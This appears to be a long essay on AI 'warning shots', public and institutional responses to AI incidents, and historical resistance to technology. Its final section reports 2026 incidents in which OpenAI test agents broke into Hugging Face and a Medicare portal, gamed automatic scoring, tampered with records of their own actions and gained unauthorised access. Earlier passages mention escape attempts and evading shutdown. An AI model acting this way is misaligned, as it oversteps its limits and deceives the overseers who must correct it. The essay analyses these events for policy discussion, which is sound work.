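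Everyone saw COVID-19 and nearly everyone believed it was real, but people still failed to agree and act to prepare for the next pandemic. The response to an AI disaster could fail in the same way, however many people the disaster killed.

### An attack on infrastructure

After a cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies, investigators could probably show that AI was involved, but few people would be surprised.

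Attackers who use AI can leave recognisable traces, such as code changes made faster than a person could make them. Investigators found clear signs of AI agents in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The company that runs the model may also notice the attack. In 2025 Anthropic detected and partly disrupted an operation in which its coding tool, Claude Code, had done most of the work by itself.

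The impression such an attack makes seems to depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how sophisticated it is. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. In 2021 attackers got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down in response and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Because drivers had to queue for petrol, it may be the cyberattack that Americans have felt most.

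People have known about attacks like these for years from films and the news. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and it was unclear whether AI was involved. If attacks grow slightly worse each year, people may get used to them, as they do to unusual weather, and never all become alarmed at once.

A backlash against AI development also seems unlikely at first. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had misused also make Claude crucial for defence. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is partly true, since defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If a hostile government were behind the attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that government. A backlash might become more likely if the attacks continued and people stopped believing that AI could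 defend them.

The two cases compare roughly as follows:

| Condition | Pandemic that AI helped to cause | AI-driven attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible, since attacks already happen |
| Timely | Doubtful, because the pandemic could absorb governments' attention | Probably, if it comes soon |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because attacks have been building up for years |
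| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or the AI's ability is unusually great |
| Attributed to AI | Hard to establish | Fairly easy to establish |
| Backlash | Weak, because AI also helps with medicine | Weak, because AI also helps with defence |
| Response available | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

Both incidents do worst on backlash because a technology that causes a disaster can also be useful in dealing with it. An AI company can respond to an AI disaster by recommending better AI, and may even be right about that particular disaster, whereas nobody could have recommended more asbestos in response to the discovery of asbestosis.

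### Clear warnings and early warnings

It would be circular to argue that neither of these would be a real warning shot and that a real one would wake people up. If a warning shot is an event that persuades most policymakers to stop AI development, every warning shot succeeds by definition, and we learn nothing about whether any actual event would persuade them. It is better to count every event that could alert people in time, including those that fail to, and then ask how often such events succeed.

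Around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that AI systems have since done both in tests, and describes the response as a collective shrug. Its writers are campaigning for a halt, so they may underrate the attention these results received. People also had fair reasons to doubt the results, since the systems behaved this way only some of the time, in artificial situations, and may have been playing a role. But once people have dismissed one escape attempt, they are less likely to take notice of a slightly more competent one.

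The most convincing warnings might also come too late. If engineers caught an AI system disabling security measures and copying its weights to outside computers, it would be hard to deny that the system was both capable and out of control. But a system that could do this might already be able to cause a catastrophe. One researcher, asked what evidence would be persuasive, named an AI system taking control of a data centre. Milder signs, such as a model writing insecure code or discussing escape after a user has pushed it to, come earlier and are easier to explain away.

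There may be few incidents large enough to warn people but small enough to survive. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. On this view, a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt to seize power that people could survive and learn from, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. People might then learn how to control weak systems and assume that the same methods would work on strong ones. Nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so this is a prediction about what one would probably do. If AI improves slowly and many different systems misbehave along the way, people could get several moderate warnings. There may be fewer if models can recognise when someone is testing them, because they can behave well until the test is over.

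A sudden incident would also be a poor warning of a gradual loss of control. Suppose an AI agent damages a bank's records, and Parliament responds with strict security rules for AI agents. The rules might work well, but the bank, its regulator and the ministry could keep handing their decisions to AI systems that never break any rule. Voters might even worry less about AI, because the government would seem to have dealt with the problem.

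### Did governments need to see a nuclear explosion?

Governments can believe in a danger before it causes a disaster. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Officials in Britain and the United States acted on what physicists told them, and both countries were working on such bombs years before the first test in July 1945.

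This is good evidence that governments can act on a theoretical danger, but it is less helpful as a precedent for restraint, because they acted by building the bomb. They feared that Germany would build one first, and each could start a programme without its rivals' agreement. Restraining a technology usually requires rivals to hold back too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima.

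The physicists also had to convince only a few officials, who worked in secret. As Yudkowsky notes, most of the world learned about nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Even the leading physicists did not agree at first, as Fermi's doubts show. An AI company or a ministry could similarly understand a danger well before the public did. Whether that helped would depend on whether it slowed down or tried to get ahead.

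Armies' adoption of AI suggests that many would respond to a sudden incident by trying to get ahead of their rivals. An estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse military data and speed up target selection. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Both developments could have been shocking, but each followed many smaller steps, and military planners mostly saw an advantage. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties among its soldiers by up to 30 percent. If the public sees machines being destroyed instead of soldiers being killed, it is likely to want more machines.

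### What would change experts' minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI what evidence would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and 11 experts worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued online and spoke on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

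The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried expert put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

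Participants then estimated how likely various events were by 2030 and how much each would change their view. Such estimates have to fit together. For any event,

*P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event).*

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If seeing this would raise their estimate to 28 percent, then not seeing it by 2030 must lower the estimate to about 15.7 percent. A person who would take a warning seriously should therefore be somewhat reassured if it never comes.

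The same rule limits what sceptics can expect. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and would raise it to 1 percent after a certain event, cannot give that event more than a 10 percent chance. Anyone who is confident that the danger is tiny must also be fairly confident that no strong evidence for it will appear. Such evidence would therefore surprise them, and surprise is one of the eight conditions.

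These are the median answers for some of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not fit the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Worried experts: chance of event | Worried experts: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
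| A warning shot | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 17% | 32% / 22% |
| Two incidents with large and rising numbers of deaths | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23% |
| Superforecasters revise their views on AI risk | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers revise their views on AI risk | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |

A report from evaluators would shift the sceptics' views more than a warning shot would. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would give some weight to real demonstrations of the dangers those arguments predict. An accident might show only that AI can be harmful, whereas a system that copied itself and avoided shutdown would confirm part of the theory. No single event came close to ending the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the evaluators' answer, whichever way it went, to narrow the gap for a typical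 pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The estimates for deadly incidents are less reliable. The study included two versions of the question about escalating incidents. In the second, the sceptics' estimate rose to 1.3 percent, but the worried experts' estimate fell to 17 percent. This may be because an incident can be bad news about AI and good news about how people will respond, and the worried experts weighed the two differently.

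Both groups said the people they trusted would strongly influence them. The sceptics would change their estimate if superforecasters did, and the worried experts would if respected researchers on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is a sensible one, that people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But it could also be like the smoke-filled room, with everyone watching everyone else. Either way, an incident might change minds mostly indirectly, by persuading a few trusted people who then persuade the rest.

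Some of the evidence has since appeared. AI has solved well-known open problems in mathematics, though neither group had expected to learn much about the risk from such results. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to what the sceptics said would shift their views, because the agents got into computers they were not supposed to reach. But it did not show that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and keep running when people try to shut it down, which was the finding the sceptics had named. The question remains open until 2030.

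Even if that finding came tomorrow, the sceptics' median estimate would rise only to about 1 percent. That may be enough to prompt action. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of such a disaster would call for the same policies. So a warning could lead people to agree on a policy even if they still disagreed about the probability.

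The study involved only 22 people, none of whom had to make a decision as a minister would, and people are not necessarily good at predicting what will change their minds. It also asked about extinction and collapse, which are narrower than a loss of control. The sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried experts' was 2045. Many sceptics therefore expected humans to lose their central role eventually but thought there was plenty of time.

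The sceptics may also be right. A reader of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, argues that if a long argument fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong reason to doubt the argument. On this view, a lack of alarm could be a sound judgement that the evidence is weak.

One small result supports Grace's view of how concern spreads. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. A product launch, without any disaster, had drawn some of the attention that people hope a warning shot will draw.

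### Having a response ready

Yudkowsky doubts that a shock can rescue a badly prepared society. He proposes a "law of continued failure", under which a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those passwords. A country able to respond well to the theft would have chosen better security in the first place.

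That claim is too strong as a general rule. Governments allowed CFCs in spray cans for decades and then dealt with them fairly well. NASA recovered after a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed its three crew members during a rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers concluded that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe had probably started the fire, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

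*Will there be warning shots?* uses the same case to explain why AI companies might learn less from an incident than NASA did. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could find what had gone wrong and fix it. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until it misbehaves less often, without knowing exactly why it misbehaved. So even a government that took an AI incident very seriously might not be able to find out what to fix.

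Governments can also take a shock seriously and respond to the wrong thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some US officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The supplement takes this as a sign that even a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to push for one. It is also a reason to be careful about which plans are prepared in advance, because a frightened government may adopt whichever one is most readily available.

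Even people who doubt that a warning will come have strong reasons to prepare for one. Officials can draft emergency powers, decide who would investigate an incident and make sure that companies keep the records an investigator would need. These records would help directly with attribution, where the pandemic case was weakest. Officials can also rehearse their response, as schools do for fires. Most of these steps are inexpensive, so little would be wasted if AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared. To avoid using the plans on the wrong occasion, governments could agree, before anyone is frightened or has a particular company to defend, which findings would trigger which response.

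## Whether people would resist, and whether they could

Emergency plans achieve little unless somebody makes a government use them. People have put pressure on governments and companies in the past by voting, striking, withholding money or refusing to fight. To do the same to keep control over AI, they would need both the will to resist and the power to do so. The will may grow while the power shrinks, because people tend to get angrier as they lose more, but employers and governments have less to fear from strikes as AI takes over more of the work.

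### Would people just watch?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts of a gradual loss of control leave out how people would respond. His August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. Both rely on positive feedback, which amplifies a change. For example, a firm automates, grows richer and lobbies for rules that let it automate more. Neither includes much negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does. Jedlička objects that this treats people as passive, although societies have often fought back when a new technology threatened their way of life.

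He describes several ways people might change the course of AI, one of which is through how they interpret it. People act on what they believe about a technology, and their actions have real effects even if the belief is wrong, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. If a company dismisses staff after a bad business decision and the public blames AI, people are still angry at AI. Resistance could therefore begin before AI has done much harm, or be aimed at the wrong target.

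Jedlička expects some people to mobilise against AI and others to mobilise in response to defend it. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also thinks any loss of control is unlikely to happen at the same speed everywhere, because the European Union regulates AI fairly strictly, China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures.

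The last two mechanisms are psychological and work in opposite directions. People become attached to whatever responds to and comforts them. In a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Jedlička expects it where AI systems watch people or tell them what to do.

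Reactance is probably a poor defence against gradual loss of control, because people feel it only when they notice a threat to a particular freedom. An employee may resent a manager who orders her to use AI, but she has nobody to resent if she hands over a little more of her work each month because it is convenient.

A "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI becomes so capable that it transforms the world. Jedlička's main proposal is that people who expect this might first cause a "social singularity", a break in society large enough to redirect the development of AI. Predicting a technological singularity might then help prevent it. This would be the best possible timing for resistance, since people would act while institutions still needed them. But Jedlička also accepts that people might ignore the warnings, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing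 order for decades.

His critique gives much more reason to think that somebody would resist than that they would succeed. He gives no probabilities and uses history to suggest possibilities, not to predict. Two of his main examples, the Luddites and the Swing riots, ended with the army restoring order. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance more than he suggests. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and much of their argument is about why that might not be enough.

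### Why revolts come as a surprise

Even if most people wanted to resist, nobody could easily predict whether they would. Suppose ten translators at an agency are thinking of striking over AI, and each will join only if enough colleagues are already on strike. The first translator needs 0 others, the second needs 1, and so on up to the tenth, who needs 9. The first walks out alone, then the second joins, then the third, until all ten are on strike.

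At another agency the joining points are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first translator walks out and nobody follows. A slight difference in one person's joining point is enough to reduce a complete strike to a single striker.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked this out for a crowd of 100 people who might riot. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in one town and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds were almost identical. In general, if *F(r)* is the share of people whose joining point is *r* or lower, then

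*share who have joined at the next step = F(share who have joined so far).*

The process stops when nobody new has a reason to join. Granovetter also modelled a more natural crowd of 100, in which joining points followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much the joining points varied, was just under 12.2, about six people rioted, but when it was just above 12.2, nearly everyone did. The average willingness to riot was the same in both cases, so a poll that measured only the average would have missed the difference.

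Luck also affects whether a crowd riots. Imagine random crowds of 100 gathering in a large city where people's joining points are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. A crowd has a 37 percent chance of having nobody who would start a riot, and another 14 percent chance of having one person who would start and nobody who would be the first to follow. So just over half of the crowds do essentially nothing, even though a crowd that exactly matched the city's mix of joining points would all riot.

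People also hide what they think. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, assumes that people weigh two things when they take a side in public: the rewards of belonging to a large group and the discomfort of pretending. Let *x* be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of society that this person expects to support it openly. In the simplest version of the model, where both considerations count equally, the person joins the opposition when

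*S + x > 1.*

Someone with an *x* of 0.7 therefore stays quiet until they expect more than 30 percent of society to speak up. If everyone had an *x* of 0.7 and expected the others to stay quiet, the government would appear to have no opponents. If an event then convinced people that a third of the country was about to protest, they would all protest.

Kuran uses this to explain why some revolutions surprised even the revolutionaries. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, weeks before the Russian Revolution began, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see it.

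Campaigners may misjudge their own strength for a similar reason. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes experiments in which a committed minority could change a whole group's behaviour once it reached about a quarter of the members. In one case, adding a single activist was enough to turn failure into success. At 22 or 23 percent, a minority seemed to be failing because it had hardly more effect than one of 10 percent.

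These models only partly fit resistance to AI. Kuran's examples come from monarchies where open opposition was dangerous, whereas people in a democracy can vote in secret and tell a pollster that they dislike AI. They may have more reason to hide their dislike at work. A nurse who distrusts the software that decides which patients to see first may keep quiet to avoid seeming old-fashioned, and mistake her colleagues' silence for approval.

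A calm public is thus weak evidence that people would accept a loss of control. Counting on a sudden revolt is equally risky, because in the same models a discontented society can stay quiet forever. A revolt could show within days that millions of people wanted change, but even if they agreed on what they opposed, they might need months or years to agree on what to do about AI.

### Levers that AI could weaken

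People's power to resist would depend mainly on what they can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed them. A government that wanted skilled workers, reliable taxpayers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI could supply the work, revenue and force, that reason would weaken. People would lose some of these sources of leverage much sooner than others.

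A strike fails once the employer can operate without the strikers for longer than they can go without pay. This could happen before AI can do every job. A publisher could outlast a translators' strike if AI produced acceptable translations. But a power station with an automated control room would still need people to replace a broken transformer, and so would the data centres it supplies. Office workers would therefore probably lose the power to strike effectively first, while electricians and technicians in chip factories would keep it until robots could do their physical work. The last essential workers could bring a lot to a halt, but there would be few of them, and it might be cheap to buy their loyalty.

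Workers can also refuse to enter an industry that they consider harmful. Refusing stops working once AI can do the specialised work that a company can't find willing people to do. That could happen long before AI replaces most workers, since a few hundred experts may be enough to delay a project, and AI would only have to replace them.

Boycotts can still work after production is automated, because even a bakery without staff has to sell its bread. They fail when businesses earn most of their money from each other, from governments or from AI systems that buy things on their own account. Long before that, customers might depend on government payments, which would give whoever set the payments power over them. Boycotts already have little effect on AI that people never buy directly, such as the software a bank uses to assess their loans.

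Taxation gives people influence even though few ever refuse to pay, because a government that relies on taxing workers' earnings loses revenue when they are ill, badly educated or unwilling to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. People would lose this influence only if AI produced most of the taxable income. They would lose it more easily if a few large companies paid most of the tax, since the government would then need less cooperation from everyone else.

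Norway shows that oil money does not have to ruin a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in the North Sea, and they have lasted. That is encouraging for countries that enter the age of AI as democracies. But Norwegians still do the country's work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs its people for none of these.

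Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders, and because it can't treat the people it recruits them from too badly. In early 1917 many observers thought a Russian revolution impossible as long as the army was loyal, and the tsar fell after soldiers in the capital changed sides. A government could escape this restraint without automating its whole army if it had enough machines to hold the capital and other key places, and a small, carefully chosen staff to arm and repair them. Armies already use unmanned weapons, so in some countries people could lose this check on their government while most of them still had jobs.

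Surveillance could make the problem worse. In Granovetter's example, a government could prevent a riot of 100 people by finding and arresting just the one who would start it.

Nothing about AI stops people from casting and counting votes, so elections could easily outlast the other forms of leverage. But governments respect elections partly because, if they didn't, officials might disobey, workers might strike and soldiers might refuse to clear the streets. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to find it easier to roll back rights as they come to depend less on the population. A vote also achieves little if the winners can no longer direct the systems that carry out policy.

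This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and no country has yet lost any of these levers to AI. Its weak point is that people who lose one lever could still use another. A government with robot soldiers but human electricians, for example, could still face a general strike. People could also protect a lever by law, for instance by requiring human crews for weapons used inside the country.

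Timing may matter more than whether every means of resistance eventually fails. In a hypothetical country, a general strike could force the government to restrict AI at any point up to year six, but most people don't want restrictions until year eight. Resistance fails there because a strike no longer works by the time most people want restrictions.

### The Luddites and the Swing riots

The best-known resistance to machines came from people with little influence. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, broke knitting frames and other machines they blamed for low pay and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected areas. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

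The Swing riots of 1830 were larger, and historians have much better data on them. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer of them. Starting in Kent, labourers burned barns, attacked machines and sent threatening letters from a mythical "Captain Swing". Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

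Caprettini and Voth searched old newspapers and farming surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those parishes and 13.6 percent of the others. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. So Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type, because soil influenced how much wheat farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. This comparison also indicated that the machines caused unrest.

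Nearly three quarters of the parishes known to have threshing machines had no riot, even though the machines threatened people's main winter income. Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, and the machines caused more unrest where enclosure had taken away common land. If AI took over many occupations at once, displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to turn to, so they might resist more than farm labourers did, though generous public payments could make them resist less.

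The great wave of riots also came late, 44 years after Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, although the machines spread faster after 1810. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped to set off the riots. This fits the models of sudden revolt, in which a long-standing grievance needs a trigger.

The government answered the Swing riots with troops and special courts. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing* (Griffin, 2009) reports that courts in five counties tried 992 cases in under a month and sentenced 227 people to death. Five people were hanged and 359 were transported to Australia. The encyclopedia entry *Swing riots* gives national totals of 19 executions, 481 people transported and more than 700 imprisoned.

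Griffin argues that this did not simply crush the movement. In south-eastern England, there were nearly 11 times as many arson attacks from late December 1830 to the end of 1831 as an earlier standard history had counted. The punishments sometimes made people angrier. A clergyman in Hampshire reported that his parishioners had been ready to accept that they had done wrong, but turned bitter when the court condemned six men to death. In the summer of 1831, labourers at Bridge in Kent seized and destroyed a farmer's scythes, which needed fewer workers than sickles, and the farmer came to terms with the labourers. But by the autumn of 1833, only scattered protests remained.

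The riots may also have changed national politics. *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015) finds that people who had seen the violence became more likely to vote for politicians who supported parliamentary reform. But Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize*, studied how members of Parliament voted on reform in March 1831 and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support mattered, while rural violence did not. Both findings can be true, since the riots may have influenced voters more than the politicians already in Parliament. Reform came in 1832, but it left farm labourers without a vote.

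The riots' effect on the spread of machines is less certain. An earlier working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting grew more slowly for decades in areas that had seen riots. The summary of the published article leaves this out, so it is best treated as a possibility.

The labourers had no vote, and the soldiers obeyed their orders. When the labourers did gain something, it was often because other people still had influence or still needed them. Middle-class voters could elect reformers, and farmers with threshing machines still needed people to bring in the harvest. If AI weakened everyone's influence at the same time, people who lost their jobs would find fewer powerful allies.

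### Modified crops and nuclear power

Opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power achieved much more. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and shoppers' hostility led supermarkets to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the delay in approvals had broken trade rules, but the crops remained rare in Europe. In 2019 they covered about 190 million hectares worldwide and little more than 100,000 in the EU, nearly all in Spain.

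In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 percent voted no, a majority of some 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. In Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the reactor was never built. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government shut eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023, although nuclear power had supplied over a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010.

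These campaigns could apply effective pressure through means such as votes, courts and consumer spending. They also had convenient targets, since a reactor needs a licence and a few supermarket chains sell much of Europe's food. It probably helped even more that most people gave up little by refusing. Modified maize, for example, looked and tasted much like any other maize, so European shoppers had little reason to miss it. AI is harder to refuse, because users notice its benefits every day and the main substitute is their own effort.

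Neither campaign stopped the technology elsewhere. Europe kept importing millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed, and France kept getting most of its electricity from nuclear power. Some regions could likewise restrict AI while others did not, as Jedlička expects. The regions that restricted it would keep skills and working practices that the rest of the world could learn from. But AI-run companies abroad might put pressure on French companies to automate or go out of business, whereas modified maize grown in Iowa puts little pressure on French farmers to give up control of their farms.

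Success also doesn't show that the campaigners were right, because the public can stop useful technologies as well as dangerous ones. Germany replaced some of its nuclear power with coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

### Resistance to AI so far

Hollywood's writers won one of the clearest early victories over the use of AI, and they could win it because the studios still needed them. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, starting in May 2023. Under their agreement with the studios, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not make writers use it and had to tell them if material they were given came from AI.

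The agreement didn't give anyone more power to correct or stop an AI system. It governed how one industry treated one group of workers, and it was due to expire in May 2026. But by keeping human writers necessary, it protected their ability to strike again. If people lose control gradually, keeping a means of applying pressure may be more useful than winning a particular dispute.

Resistance to data centres affects AI more directly, because AI companies need huge amounts of computing power. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion worth of US projects that opponents helped to block and $46 billion worth that they helped to delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Many opponents were worried about water, noise and electricity bills. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue, and its developers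 then pursued it outside the city.

Such campaigns protect a neighbourhood but usually have little effect on AI development as a whole. They could affect control over AI if many places refused at once, or if a national government extended local limits to the whole country. Even then, a limit on buildings would slow the training of new models without giving people more control over those already in use. A company can also offer cheaper electricity or recycle its water, and campaigners who objected only to bills or water use may then drop their opposition.

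In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. These are the two largest school districts in the United States, but their rules don't cover what children do at home or restrict AI companies. The rules might still help people keep control later, because adults who have learned to write and calculate without AI can check its work. A ban will not achieve this if schools teach those skills badly.

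Some protesters have directly targeted the development of advanced AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by planting bad data in their training material. Unlike most disputes over data centres, these actions are about control, but he acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. So far the most effective resistance has mostly protected jobs, neighbourhoods and classrooms, while people who object to the loss of control itself have had much less bargaining power.

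### The people who would defend AI

People who tried to resist would also face opposition. Jedlička expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc, with money and political influence, of people who work for AI companies, supply them or depend on them in other ways. People whose pension funds had invested heavily in AI might join them, as might people whose closest companion was a chatbot. The software developers who told METR that they didn't want to work without AI would also have had a reason to oppose a ban.

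Kuran's rule gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that opposing AI would also cost a person something, such as a job or a companion, and call that cost *d*. The person would then join the opposition only when

*S + x > 1 + d.*

A person with an *x* of 0.7 and nothing to lose personally joins once they expect more than 30 percent of society to join. If their *d* is 0.2, they join only if they expect more than 50 percent to. If *d* is larger than *x*, they never join, even if they expect everyone else to. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how people could dislike what AI was doing to society and still defend it.

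Reactance can help this bloc too. People who have come to rely on AI may feel that a ban takes away their freedom, and they would notice a ban at once, whereas a gradual loss of influence has no single moment when its opponents would notice it. The bloc would also grow as people used AI for more of their lives, while strikes and boycotts became less effective.

But people who depend on AI do not have to oppose control over it. Airline passengers depend on aircraft and still want an authority that can ground unsafe planes. A patient whose treatment relies on AI has a stronger reason than most to want doctors who can overrule it. Campaigns to switch AI off would probably unite the bloc against them, but the bloc could divide over a demand that people be able to correct AI and that hospitals and power companies be able to manage without it for a while. AI companies might still object to the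 cost, and keeping staff who can take over is expensive, but some of the people who rely on AI most would have reason to support these requirements.

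## How the public, companies and governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and nobody at OpenAI knew for days. Nobody died, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. This was close to the kind of small, survivable incident that people had hoped would serve as a warning, so the following months give some evidence of how a society responds to one.

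### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that people can download.

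In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had tried to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, concluded otherwise. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the models could already produce false answers. They broke in mainly to learn how to get those answers past the automatic scoring, and they also tampered with records of their own actions. The tampering is more worrying than looking up answers, because people cannot correct a system if they cannot trust the record of what it did.

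OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but those on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

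The delay mattered. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

### The Medicare breach

An earlier incident took much longer to become public. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

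Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported it.

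| Who learned of it | Hugging Face, days after 8 July | Medicare, days after 19 June |
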